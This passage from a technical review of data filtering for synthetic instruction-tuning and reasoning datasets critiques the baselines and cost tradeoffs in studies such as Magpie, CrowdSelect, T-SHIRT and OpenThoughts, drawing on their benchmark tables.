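- The small Llama rates each instruction's quality from "very poor" to "excellent", and its difficulty from "very easy" to "very hard".
- A reward model scores the response.
- The reward difference is that score minus the score of an answer by the pretrained Llama-3, which gets the URIAL prompt. A positive difference means that the response is better than what the pretrained model could already write.
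- The neighbor distance is the distance from an instruction's embedding to the nearest other one. Every filter requires only that it be above zero, which removes little more than exact duplicates.
- Most of the filters finish by keeping the longest responses among the pairs that remain.

Xu and colleagues tried six combinations on the million pairs from the larger model and trained Llama-3-8B on each selection. The table shows five of the combinations, with two unfiltered sets for comparison. Arena-Hard scores are win rates against GPT-4 on 500 difficult user requests.

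| Training set | Instruction quality | Difficulty | Rule for responses | Pairs | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, ordinary | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 300,000 | any | any | none | 300,000 | 21.65 | 22.19 | 15.9 |
| Whole pool | any | any | none | 1,000,000 | 24.16 | 23.93 | 16.7 |
| Filter 1 | average or better | any | reward above −12, longest | 300,000 | 25.08 | 29.47 | 18.9 |
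| Filter 2 | good or better | easy or harder | reward above −12, longest | 300,000 | 25.15 | 26.50 | 18.9 |
| Filter 4 | good or better | easy or harder | reward difference above 0, longest | 300,000 | 24.20 | 25.33 | 17.9 |
| Filter 5 | good or better | easy or harder | reward above −12 | 338,000 | 24.85 | 25.12 | 18.4 |
| Filter 6 | any | half easy, half harder | reward above −12, longest | 200,000 | 23.20 | 28.43 | 17.9 |

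All six filters beat the unfiltered 300,000 on every measure, and no filter was best on all of them. Their length-controlled scores are within two points of each other, and each win rate has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the choice of filter made little measurable difference.

The length rule seems to help mostly because the judge favors longer responses. Filter 5 keeps everything that passes its quality rules, and Filter 2 drops only the 38,000 shortest responses from that set, which changes the scores very little. Filter 1 also admits instructions of average quality, so its length rule selects from many more pairs. The student trained on Filter 1's data has the same length-controlled win rate as Filter 2's, but its ordinary win rate is three points higher. Filter 6 has the second-highest ordinary win rate and the lowest length-controlled win rate.

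The choice of baseline may also exaggerate the benefit of filtering. The unfiltered set is the first 300,000 pairs, not a random sample. Xu and colleagues generated the pool in batches, with the initial 300,000 pairs at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and later ones at between 1.1 and 1.25, and found that higher temperatures made the instructions harder and much more varied. If the unfiltered set is that initial batch, it comes from the least varied part of the pool, while the filters could pick from all of it. Some of the 3.4-point lead on the length-controlled score might then come from variety that a random sample would also have had.

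Evol-Instruct and Magpie data remain in use. *HSS-Synth* (2026) compares its own dataset with 14 others, including both, and *T-SHIRT* (2025) tests selection methods on 300,000 Magpie pairs that had already been through a Magpie filter.

### FineInstructions: templates filled from documents

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) built *FineInstructions* to provide enough instruction data to pretrain a model on nothing else. They collected queries that people had put to chatbots, search engines and forums, and replaced specific details with blanks to make about 18 million templates. An embedding model matches each web document with templates it could fill. A small language model then fills in the blanks and takes an answer from the document, mostly by copying. For example, the pipeline matched a template about the effects of a medical condition with a mailing-list post about diabetes and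 flossing. The resulting question asks about the effects of diabetes, and the answer lists gum disease, dry mouth and lost teeth, with the post's misspellings intact. The answer is faithful to the post but covers only effects on the mouth.

This pipeline filters at almost every step. It removes harmful queries and those that overlap with common benchmarks, and it ignores matches below a similarity threshold. At least 80% of an answer must come directly from the document. Finally, a judge model with 3.8 billion parameters rates each pair from 1 to 5, and the pipeline keeps only those rated 4 or 5, which leaves more than a billion pairs.

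Patel and colleagues tested this last step by pretraining 1.8-billion-parameter models with and without it, on equal numbers of tokens. The AlpacaEval judge preferred the model trained on filtered pairs in 61.4% of comparisons when the data came from a 300-billion-token corpus, but in only 46.5% when it came from a 23-billion-token corpus. Accuracy on knowledge questions changed by less than two points either way. Patel and colleagues conclude that the step improves performance overall, but the results are mixed. They also concern pretraining, in which a model must learn its knowledge as well as the format of an answer.

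### The gain of a filter

To ask whether filtering stacks with synthetic data, one needs a measure of what the filter contributes. Let $F_n(P)$ be the $n$ pairs that a filter selects from a pool $P$, let $R_n(P)$ be $n$ random pairs from the same pool, and let $\bar{s}$ be the average score of students trained on a set. The filter's gain is

$$G(F, P) = \bar{s}\left(F_n(P)\right) - \bar{s}\left(R_n(P)\right)$$

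A filter stacks with synthetic data if its gain is above zero on a synthetic pool. Whether the gain is as large there as on a pool that people wrote is a separate question. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Pool (invented scores) | Random 10,000 | Filtered 10,000 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 50 | 56 | 6 |
| Synthetic | 58 | 60 | 2 |

In this example the filter stacks, but it improves the score only a third as much on synthetic data as on human-written pairs. If the benefits of filtering and of synthetic data simply added up, the filtered synthetic set would score 64. Someone who compared only the filtered sets might credit the combination because the synthetic set scores higher. But the filtered synthetic set would still beat every human-written set if it scored 57, and in that case the filter would have done harm, since a random 10,000 synthetic pairs score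 58. The same table can be used to compare two teachers, with the weaker one in the first row and the stronger in the second.

Comparing two gains takes many training runs because the difference between them depends on four noisy scores. Suppose single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, as they did across Xia and colleagues' random samples for one of their students. If each score is averaged over $k$ runs, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of $2 \times 0.8/\sqrt{k}$, or 1.6 points for single runs. Detecting a one-point difference at two standard errors would take about ten runs per score. Few of the experiments described so far have close to that many.

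The pools also need to be comparable, and Dolly and Alpaca are not. A cleaner comparison keeps the same instructions and changes the source of the responses, roughly as Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4 do.

In Magpie, filtering raised the student's length-controlled score by 0.7 points when the 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote the pairs and by 3.4 points when the 70-billion-parameter Llama did. On Arena-Hard, the changes were −0.9 and +3.0. Filtering helped more with the stronger teacher's data, but teacher strength may not be the reason. The two filters used different rules, one kept a tenth of its pool and the other three tenths, and neither baseline was a random sample.

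### Equal size or the whole pool

Many researchers report how much a filtered set improves on the whole pool, which is not the gain defined above. The two are related as follows:

$$\text{filtered} - \text{whole pool} = (\text{filtered} - \text{random}) + (\text{random} - \text{whole pool})$$

The last term is the effect of training a student on fewer pairs, which can be positive or negative. In Li and colleagues' study of answer divergence, the Qwen student did better on 10,000 random pairs from Alpaca-GPT4 than on the whole pool, while the LLaMA student did worse. The same happened with WizardLM and a pool of reasoning tasks, where Qwen gained 0.7 to 1.4 points and LLaMA lost about 1.5.

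This makes some recent results hard to interpret. *Let Training Guide Selection* (Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues, 2026) reports that its filter drops 20% to 30% of the synthetic data and improves on training with all of it. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also uses the unfiltered pool as its baseline when comparing filters across teachers of three sizes. *QAQ* (2026) includes both the whole pool and a random subset as baselines, using about 310,000 synthetic coding pairs. Training on a random quarter of the pool beat training on the quarter chosen by IFD on all four of the paper's scores, by 1.8 to 3.7 points, and training on the whole pool beat both.

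### Questions or answers

A filter that removes pairs with wrong answers also changes the mix of questions. Suppose half of a pool's questions are easy and half are hard, and the teacher answers 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly. A perfect correctness filter keeps 45% of the original pool as easy pairs and 25% as hard ones, so the share of easy questions rises from half to 64%. The student gets cleaner answers but less practice on hard problems, and the gain from filtering reflects both effects.

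Separating the effects of filtering questions and filtering answers takes two experiments. To test a question filter, one teacher should answer both the selected questions and a random set. To test an answer filter, the teacher should write several answers to each question in a fixed set, so that the chosen answer can be compared with a random one.

*Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) runs something fairly close to the second test on data for training judge models. It compares 9,000 reasoning examples that all reached the right verdict with 9,000 unchecked ones. Checking the verdicts brought no clear benefit, and the project dropped the step to save compute.

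Other pipelines combine the two kinds of filter. *DS2-Instruct* (Xu, Samia and Liu, 2026), which is unrelated to the rating correction method DS2, has Qwen2.5-72B answer each synthetic question several times. It discards the questions on which the answers disagree too much and keeps the majority answer for the rest. This step improved a Mistral-7B student in all four subjects tested. But it both removes questions and improves the remaining answers, so it's unclear which change helped. It may also discard questions that are hard rather than badly written.

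Magpie's appendix shows how much the answers can matter. Xu and colleagues kept the questions from the 300,000 pairs that their filter had selected from the smaller Llama's output, and had Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which they consider about as good as the Llama or slightly weaker, write new answers. The student's length-controlled win rate fell from 22.7% to 15.0%, a larger change than any of the six filters made. Xu and colleagues call the drop slight, and the student still beat those trained on other public datasets. Part of the drop may have come from replacing Llama's long, high-reward answers, since the filter had chosen the pairs partly for them.

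### Filtering or spending the money elsewhere

A filter can only remove pairs that the developer has already paid to generate. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), a project on German law, describes its reviewer model as "strictly subtractive". The reviewer cut 31,777 question-answer pairs to 23,905, so each remaining pair cost about a third more to generate. If generating a pair with the teacher costs $c$, scoring it costs $r$, and the filter keeps a share $k$, each selected pair costs $(c + r)/k$. The developer could instead spend the same money on more pairs or a better teacher.

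Magpie allows a rough test because Xu and colleagues report that generating 1,000 pairs costs $0.12 with the smaller Llama and $1.10 with the larger one. The costs below are based on those prices and exclude scoring and training.

| Training set | Generation cost | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 unfiltered, larger teacher | $330 | 21.65 | 15.9 |
| 3 million unfiltered, smaller teacher | $360 | 22.96 | 16.1 |
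| 1 million unfiltered, larger teacher | $1,100 | 24.16 | 16.7 |
| 300,000 filtered from that million | $1,100 | 25.08 | 18.9 |

Ten times as many pairs from the smaller teacher gave slightly better results than the set from the larger teacher, for about the same price. At $1,100, the filtered set did better than the full million pairs and was much cheaper to train on. Comparing the filtered set with the whole pool is right for a developer who has already generated the pool, but it doesn't show how well the filter selects pairs.

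More data eventually stops helping. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at fixed budgets, training three models with instruction tuning followed by preference training. For general helpfulness, the researchers priced a human-labeled example at $1.30 and a synthetic one at about a cent, so $400 pays for 307 human-labeled examples or about 39,000 synthetic ones. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which two of the models leveled off and the third got worse. The researchers think the limit comes from the quality of the data, since a single 8-billion-parameter model wrote all of it. A filter or a stronger teacher might help past that point, though they tested neither. Human data overtook synthetic data on helpfulness for two of the three models, but only at $13,000.

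The kind of data added also matters. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) compares ways to fill a training set of fixed size in mathematics and physics. A new real question helped more than another answer to an old one, and another answer helped more than a question that a model had made up from the existing ones. Adding synthetic questions had seemed useful only because it made the training set larger.

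Developers can also choose what to generate, and how much, before they generate it. *Spend Wisely* (2025) treats how much data to generate and how much to select in each round as a single budget problem. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) choose which examples the teacher writes next based on the student's current state. For the same number of examples, or the same amount of teacher compute, this produced better students than generating everything in advance. Simple selection rules that need little compute tended to work better than methods designed specifically for language models.

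## Does filtering still help as the model that writes the data gets stronger?

Many filters look for bad answers, and a stronger model writes fewer of them, so the gain from removing errors should shrink as generators improve. In Superfiltering, training on the filtered data clearly beat training on the full pool for Alpaca, but only barely for Alpaca-GPT4. In Magpie, however, filtering helped more on the stronger teacher's data.

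### How much a filter can remove

Suppose a share $e$ of a pool's pairs are bad. A filter catches a share $c$ of the bad pairs and wrongly drops a share $w$ of the good ones. Among the pairs it keeps, the share of bad ones is

$$e' = \frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c) + (1-e)(1-w)}$$

Suppose the filter removes 80% of bad pairs and 20% of good ones. If 300 of 1,000 pairs are bad, it keeps 60 bad pairs and 560 good ones, so 9.7% of what remains is bad. If only 50 are bad, it keeps 10 bad pairs and 760 good ones.

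| Error rate before | Error rate after | Share of pool discarded | Share of discarded pairs that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.7% | 38% | 37% |
| 15% | 4.2% | 29% | 59% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 23% | 83% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 21% | 96% |

The filter is equally accurate in every row, but a cleaner pool has fewer bad pairs for it to find. It lowers the error rate by 20 points in the worst pool and by less than 4 in the pool with a 5% error rate. The share of data lost falls much more slowly, because the filter still drops a fifth of the good pairs. With a 5% error rate, a developer would have to generate 30% more data to end up with the same number of pairs.

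A strong generator's remaining errors may also be harder to spot. If the filter catches only 40% of them, it lowers a 5% error rate to 3.8% and still discards 21% of the pool. This calculation covers only errors, but a filter that removes repetition or changes the mix of topics can help even if every answer is correct.

### Three generators and two gates

In June 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared filters on data from three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote about 8,000 question-answer pairs from the same 1,500 passages, 500 each from commercial contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia. The researchers planted errors in roughly 20% of the pairs so they would know which ones a filter should reject. These errors included answers that contradicted the passage and answers that relied on what the model had learned in training instead of the passage.

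The filter has two gates. At the source gate, a judge model checks the claims in an answer against the passage the generator used. At the reward gate, a judge model grades the instruction-answer pair for general quality without seeing the passage.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with LoRA on each version of the data and tested it on 1,400 new questions. Most training sets had about 3,000 pairs (the one that had passed only the source gate had 5,000), so the unfiltered set is roughly a random baseline. The scores below are ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure that Self-Instruct uses to find near-copies, used here to compare the student's answers with reference answers.

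| Training data | 1.7B generator | 4B generator | 8B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.5227 | 0.5577 | 0.5734 |
| Source gate only | 0.5372 | 0.5535 | 0.5761 |
| Reward gate only | 0.5368 | 0.5599 | 0.5667 |
| Both gates | 0.5388 | 0.5606 | 0.5764 |
| Both gates, with repair of rejected pairs | 0.5382 | 0.5604 | 0.5585 |

The two gates together added 0.016 with the weakest generator, the 1.7B model, and 0.003 with each of the others. Replacing the 1.7B generator with the 4B one added 0.035 without any filter, and moving up to the 8B one added another 0.016. The 1.7B model's filtered data still produced a worse student than the 4B model's unfiltered data.

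Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that the small differences between filters may be noise, given 1,400 test questions. The results for the two larger generators support this. The source gate alone lowered the 4B score by 0.004, and the reward gate alone lowered the 8B score by 0.007, so a gain of 0.003 can't be distinguished from no gain. The gain with the 1.7B generator is more convincing because all four filtered sets beat the unfiltered one by at least 0.014.

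The advantage of a larger generator also depends on the measure. ROUGE-L rewards shared wording, so some of the larger models' lead may come from phrasing closer to the reference answers. Faithfulness measures how similar the student's answers were to the source passages, and the unfiltered sets from all three generators scored between 0.853 and 0.854. The highest score, 0.868, came from the weakest generator's data after filtering and repair.

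### Why the gain shrank

Fewer errors in the larger models' data can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers planted errors at about the same rate for all three generators. The gates also caught more of the planted errors in the larger models' pairs. With a 14-billion-parameter judge and no repair, the gates caught 20% of the answers that contradicted their passage in the 1.7B model's data, 82% in the 4B model's and 89% in the 8B model's. If the unfiltered training sets contained these errors, as the design implies, filtering should have helped the 8B data more than the 1.7B data.

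Perhaps the planted errors did the student little harm, and the gain with the 1.7B generator came from removing that model's own poor pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that 3,000 training pairs are too few to show differences between filters. The experiment shows that filtering helps less with stronger generators, but it doesn't establish that their cleaner data is the reason.

Filtering also did not discard less of the stronger models' data. With the 14B judge, the gates rejected about 42% of the pairs from each generator. Since only about 20% had planted errors, the gates must have rejected more than a quarter of the other pairs. With a 35B judge, they rejected 58% to 67% of all pairs, including about half or more of those without planted errors. Some of the latter were probably bad, but the gates still seem to wrongly reject more than the 20% of good pairs assumed in the calculation.

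The two gates rejected largely different pairs. Both gates rejected between 23% and 32% of the pairs that at least one of them rejected, depending on the generator and the judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a pipeline needs both gates. With the 35B judge, though, the overlap is low partly because the reward gate rejected so much. On the 8B model's data, the reward gate rejected 54% of the pairs, the source gate rejected 26%, and 18% failed both. So the reward gate also rejected about two thirds of the pairs that the source gate rejected.

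Still, a general quality grade can't replace a check against the source. The researchers also tested both kinds of judging on FaithDial, which has 3,507 dialogue responses labeled for faithfulness to their sources. The 35B judge had an F1 score of 0.61 when it checked responses against the source and 0.18 when it graded general quality.

### A better teacher or a better filter

For some tasks, the choice of teacher matters a great deal. In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), a student model learned to write proofs about Rust programs. It solved 39% of the test tasks when trained on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 15% when the smaller o4-mini produced the data through the same pipeline. None of the filters in the Qwen3 experiment had nearly as large an effect.

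A bigger generator doesn't always produce better data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that data from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was consistently better than data from a 3-billion-parameter one, but that data from the 70-billion-parameter version was no better than data from the 8-billion one. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter generator led to a slightly higher average score than a 27-billion-parameter one (15.31 against 14.76). In both papers, the generator rephrased existing documents for pretraining, which requires less knowledge than answering questions.

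Filtering may matter more than the choice between two strong teachers. *CLI-Universe* (2026) trained a student on AI agents' command-line work. Replacing one strong teacher with another changed the student's score by 2.2 points, while training on only the 6,000 successful runs out of 10,000 raised it by 5.2 points over training on all of them. There was no random sample of 6,000 runs for comparison.

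### Choosing among nineteen models' answers

Some recent papers report much larger gains on data from fairly strong models. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CrowdSelect*, started from 100,000 Magpie instructions, each with answers from 19 models, including GPT-4 and models from the Llama and Qwen families. Reward models had scored every answer. From these scores they computed three measures for each instruction:

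- **Difficulty** is high when the 19 answers score badly on average.
- **Separability** is the variance of the scores, so it is high when some models do well and others fail.
- **Stability** is high when larger models in a family give better answers than smaller ones.

CrowdSelect combines the three measures, sorts the instructions into ten clusters by topic, and takes the same number of top instructions from each cluster, for a total of 1,000. It pairs each instruction with its highest-scoring answer. The baseline is 1,000 random pairs, and the scores are averages of three runs. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard against the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

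| Student | Before tuning | Random 1,000 | CrowdSelect's 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.0 | 75.3 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 74.4 | 74.8 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69.0 | 72.9 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 81.6 | 78.2 | 85.2 |

CrowdSelect beat random selection, the right baseline, by 5 to 11 points, but choosing better instructions accounts for only part of the gain. On MT-Bench, Llama-3.2-3B scored 4.41 after training on random pairs and 5.13 after training on CrowdSelect's. When Li and colleagues kept CrowdSelect's instructions but paired each with a random one of the 19 answers, the score was 4.61. Most of the gain on this test seems to come from picking the best answer.

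Topic balance probably explains some of the rest. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the plain random sample scored 74.8 on Arena-Hard and CrowdSelect scored 85.5. Random instructions taken in equal numbers from each cluster scored 80.9 with 10 clusters and 83.2 with 30, so balance alone could account for more than half of the gain. Neither benchmark controls for answer length.

Li and colleagues compared choosing among 19 models' answers with taking every answer from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, one of the strongest open models of its time. Using only the 405B model's answers lowered the Arena-Hard score in 11 of 12 comparisons. When several models have answered each question, using a filter to pick the best answer to each one may work better than relying on the best model overall.

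### Scoring only the informative tokens

*T-SHIRT* aims to improve on IFD, a score that is higher the less an instruction helps a model predict the response. IFD averages over all the response's tokens, although many of them hardly depend on the instruction. After "famous scientist Albert", a model will predict "Einstein" whatever the user asked. For GPT-2 on Alpaca-GPT4, the instruction changes the log-probability of about 22% of response tokens by 0.01 or less. If the instruction raised every token's log-probability by only 0.01, the IFD score would be about 0.99, and the filter would treat the pair as excellent.

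T-SHIRT measures the change at each token and computes IFD from only the half or three quarters of tokens in the pool with the largest changes. IFD scores can also be sensitive to small changes in wording. In one example, replacing "average" with "mean" in an arithmetic question made the score drop sharply. To favor pairs with stable scores, T-SHIRT adds random noise to the numbers that represent each token and recomputes the score 30 times. It then takes the pairs with the highest average scores and keeps the half whose scores vary least.

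The comparison on Alpaca-GPT4 included both a random sample and the full pool. Each filter chose 5% of the pairs. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks, with and without GSM8K, the school mathematics test. The T-SHIRT row shows the better of two settings for each student model.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama, without GSM8K | Qwen, without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
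| Full pool | 42.2 | 52.5 | 43.6 | 49.0 |
| Random 5% | 43.0 | 49.7 | 44.7 | 52.1 |
| Longest responses | 46.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 | 52.9 |
| T-SHIRT | 47.7 | 57.6 | 46.8 | 53.4 |

T-SHIRT beat the random sample by 4.7 points with Llama and 7.9 with Qwen, but most of that lead came from one test, GSM8K. Qwen scored 33.1 on GSM8K when trained on the random sample, 77.1 when trained on the full pool and 86.8 when trained on T-SHIRT's selection. Without GSM8K, T-SHIRT's lead falls to 2.1 points for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen.

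Training on the examples selected by T-SHIRT beat training on those with the longest responses by less than a point for both students. Long responses tend to include worked steps, and a student that has learned to write out its steps will do better at arithmetic. So selection still helped on GPT-4's data, but sorting by length gave most of the gain that T-SHIRT did.

On Magpie, T-SHIRT's developers compared it only with IFD and with choosing the longest responses, using each method to select 10,000 pairs for training Qwen2.5-7B. The three rules are quite different, but the students' average scores on the six benchmarks that don't use a judge were within a point of each other, at 69.2 for T-SHIRT, 69.0 for IFD and 68.3 for the longest responses. The comparison didn't include a random sample or the full pool, so it can't show whether any filter helped on data that Magpie had already filtered.

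### Pruning a whole model's training set

Selecting 1,000 or 10,000 pairs is much more drastic than the filtering developers use for a general-purpose model. *ZGCM-1* (September 2026), which describes an open model with 7 billion parameters, tested milder filtering on a pool of about 2.08 million examples. The pool combined open datasets with data distilled from other models. The paper reports scores for three students that started from the same pretrained checkpoint.

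| Filtering | Examples | IFEval | MATH-500 | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format checks only | 2.08 million | 72.6 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 55.0 | 67.8 |
| Doubtful examples removed | 1.83 million | 71.2 | 77.6 | 65.1 | 70.6 | 65.0 | 58.4 | 68.0 |
| Only the best examples kept | 1.15 million | 71.9 | 75.4 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 67.6 | 57.9 | 68.8 |

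The strictest filter removed 45% of the pool and raised the average by about a point. The team concluded that quality matters more than volume, but they compared the filtered data with nearly all of the pool, and a random 55% might have done as well.

The average also depends heavily on one benchmark, BBH, which rose by 10.1 points, while HumanEval+, a coding test, fell by 6.2. Without BBH, the average falls from 69.6 with format checks only to 68.9 with the strictest filter. ZGCM-1 is good evidence that a developer can save compute by dropping almost half of a large pool with little loss in average score, but it is weaker evidence that the dropped examples were harmful.

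In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, the German law project, GPT-4 wrote the pairs from the text of the statutes at four levels of difficulty. The reviewer model mostly rejected pairs from the two easiest levels, where the same question was often repeated in different words. It rejected none of the 441 pairs that required several sections of law. The filter therefore seems to have removed mostly repetition, which can occur even when the generator makes few errors.

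Training on the reviewed pairs raised Gemma 3 12B's score on open questions about the civil code from 36.8 to 76.4. A simpler dataset without a reviewer raised it only to 46.6. But that dataset came from a different prompt that didn't ask for graded difficulty, so we can't tell how much the reviewer contributed.

### Repairing pairs instead of rejecting them

When most rejected pairs are good or nearly good, throwing them away discards usable data, and a developer can have a model fix them instead. *From Selection to Refinement* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for Alpaca and Dolly, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the editor.

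Their method first discards pairs that involve no reasoning, then sorts the rest into those to keep and those to repair, using the 70B model's quality labels, topic clusters and IFD scores. For each pair that needs repair, the 70B model compares the original answer with a new answer from a smaller model and lists the faults it finds. It then rewrites the instruction, and a review step checks whether the new version is better. If it isn't, the model tries again with feedback, up to three times. Finally, it rewrites the answer to match the new instruction.

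For example, in one Alpaca pair, the question was the probability of "getting a heads" in three coin flips, and the answer was 50%. The repaired question is the probability of at least one head, and its answer lists the eight outcomes to get 7/8.

The researchers tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each dataset and averaged scores on seven benchmarks over three runs. They compared repair with the raw pool and five filters, but not with a random sample. The third column shows the best of the five filters.

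| Pool | Raw pool | Best filter | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 54.3 (52,000 pairs) | 58.5 (5,000) | 61.0 (35,000) |
| Dolly | 55.7 (15,000) | 56.7 (1,500) | 60.4 (12,000) |

The math test GSM8K again has a large effect on the averages. The student scored 44.5 on it after training on raw Alpaca, 74.1 after the best filter and 77.0 after repair. Without GSM8K, the Alpaca averages are 56.0 for the raw pool, 55.9 for the best filter and 58.4 for repair. The filter's whole advantage over the raw pool came from GSM8K, while repair still leads by more than two points without it.

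The steps depend on each other. Skipping instruction repair lowered the average on Alpaca from 61.0 to 57.5. Repairing the instructions but leaving the old answers in place lowered it to 56.5 and cut the HumanEval score from 49.4 to 15.9, because many answers no longer fit their questions. The average peaked at three rounds of repair and fell to 57.9 at five, which Hu and colleagues attribute to excessive editing.

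The editor in this experiment was a much stronger model than text-davinci-003, which wrote Alpaca. Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger model rewriting much of the dataset, much as text-davinci-003 improved Self-Instruct's data by rewriting all the outputs. People wrote Dolly, but there too the student learned partly from the 70B model's text.

In the Qwen3 experiment, each generator repaired its own pairs, without a stronger editor. If an answer fell far short at the source gate, the generator tried again with instructions to rely only on the passage. If the answer nearly passed, the generator tried again at other sampling temperatures. A pair that failed the reward gate got one rewrite aimed at its weakest point. Across the three generators, these repairs raised the number of accepted pairs by 42%, from 14,047 to 19,940.

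Including repaired pairs did not clearly produce better students. With the 8B generator, students trained on a set that included them scored 0.015 lower on ROUGE-L than students trained on the unfiltered set, the worst result of the five conditions. But all the training sets held about 3,000 pairs, so the test did not measure any benefit from repair supplying more data.

Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have put these gates and repairs into CuratorKIT, an open-source Python library. It stores the source passage with each generated pair so that the judge can check the answer against the text the generator was given. When a pair fails, CuratorKIT assigns it to one of nine categories and attempts repairs for six of them. It doesn't try to repair near-duplicates, for example, because rewording a redundant pair adds little. The documentation recommends a judge that is separate from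 the generator and usually stronger, since models tend to grade their own answers leniently. That advice is easy to follow when the generator has 1.7 billion parameters. But if the generator is already the best model available, there is no stronger judge, and a filter has to rely on something else, such as a source text, a program that tests the answer, or agreement among several attempts.

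## Does filtering help with synthetic reasoning traces and agent runs?

For synthetic reasoning traces and agent runs (records of a model carrying out a task with tools), choosing good questions has helped a good deal, while removing wrong answers has often helped little or done harm. One might expect filters to work better here than on general conversation, because a program can check the final answer to a math problem or run tests on code. The filters therefore don't have to depend on a judge model's taste.

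### The OpenThoughts experiments

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, reported more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset. They split the work into steps, from finding questions to choosing a teacher, then varied one step at a time and kept the option with the best score before moving on to the next. In each experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples in math, code or science, each with a question, a reasoning trace and an answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces, except in the experiments that compared teachers.

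The score is an average over eight benchmarks: three in math, three in code and two in science. A student trained only on math questions is therefore also tested on code and science. The published standard errors are usually about half a point, but they come from testing the same student repeatedly, so they leave out the variation between training runs and between random samples of the data.

### Choosing the questions

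Guha and colleagues began with 27 sources of code questions, 21 of math questions and 14 of science questions. People had written some of the questions for forums and contests, and language models had written others, with or without a document to start from. The choice of source made a large difference. Student models trained on the best code source averaged 38.8, compared with 21.6 for the worst, and in math the averages were 38.1 and 24.4. Whether a person or a model had written the questions mattered much less. On the three math benchmarks, student models scored 58.8 with the best model-written source and 58.5 with the best human-written one.

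Guha and colleagues then combined the top 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 sources in equal shares. For code, two sources did best (41.3) and sixteen did worst (36.4). A single source was best for math, and for science one source did about as well as two. They conclude that the quality of the sources matters more than their variety. But each larger mixture added lower-ranked sources, so the experiment changed quality and variety together. It shows only that variety isn't worth adding if it means using weaker questions.

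The next step was to filter questions within the chosen sources. One filter used GPT-4o-mini to rate each question's difficulty and kept the hardest. Another used a model to answer each question directly and kept the questions with the longest answers, on the theory that those questions need more steps. The table shows the students' average scores.

| Questions kept | Math questions | Code questions | Science questions |
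|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.2 | 39.7 | 33.8 |
| Hardest | 35.5 | 43.0 | 33.5 |
| Longest answers from GPT-4.1-mini | 41.9 | 40.5 | 35.9 |
| Longest answers from GPT-4.1-nano | 39.4 | 42.2 | 35.6 |
| Longest answers from GPT-4o-mini | 6.8 | 40.8 | 34.9 |
| Chosen by embeddings | 35.4 | 36.9 | 34.9 |

Guha and colleagues tried 13 rules for math and 13 for code, and about half beat the random sample. The best rule beat random selection by 6.7 points in math, 3.3 in code and 2.1 in science. The paper's text reports gains of 4% in math and 6% in code, which don't match its full tables. Picking the best of 13 rules exaggerates its gain, but luck probably can't explain the math result, since two versions of the length rule beat random selection by more than four points.

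The same rule failed badly when GPT-4o-mini supplied the answers to the math questions, and the student's average fell to 6.8. A developer who used the rule with that model would have ruined the dataset and found out only by training a student on it.

The gain from training on the hardest code questions instead of random ones came entirely from math, where the student's score rose from 50.2 to 56.0, and science, where it rose from 40.5 to 46.4. Its score on the three coding benchmarks fell from 28.6 to 27.7. The harder questions may have given the student more practice at long reasoning without making it a better programmer. For math questions, the length rule did help in the same subject, raising the math score from 56.6 to 66.0.

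Questions that draw long answers from one model probably draw long traces from DeepSeek-R1 too. The experiments fix the number of examples, not the number of tokens, so the student may have had more text to learn from. A later step offers a partial check. When Guha and colleagues kept the longest of DeepSeek-R1's answers, the math student scored 40.5, versus 41.6 with randomly chosen answers. Longer traces didn't help by themselves there, which suggests the questions were responsible for most of the gain in math.

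### Many answers to one question

Filtering questions leaves fewer of them, but the teacher can answer each one several times. Guha and colleagues tried 1, 4 and 16 answers per question while keeping the total at 31,600 examples, so with 16 answers each there were only about 2,000 questions. They combined these settings with keeping duplicate questions, removing exact copies, or removing near-copies as well.

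Cutting the number of questions by a factor of 16 changed scores surprisingly little. With exact copies removed, the math student scored 41.7 with one answer per question and 40.1 with sixteen, while the science student scored 35.0 and 36.2. For code, several combinations scored about 41.3, within a tenth of a point of each other. Removing near-copies did not consistently improve scores.

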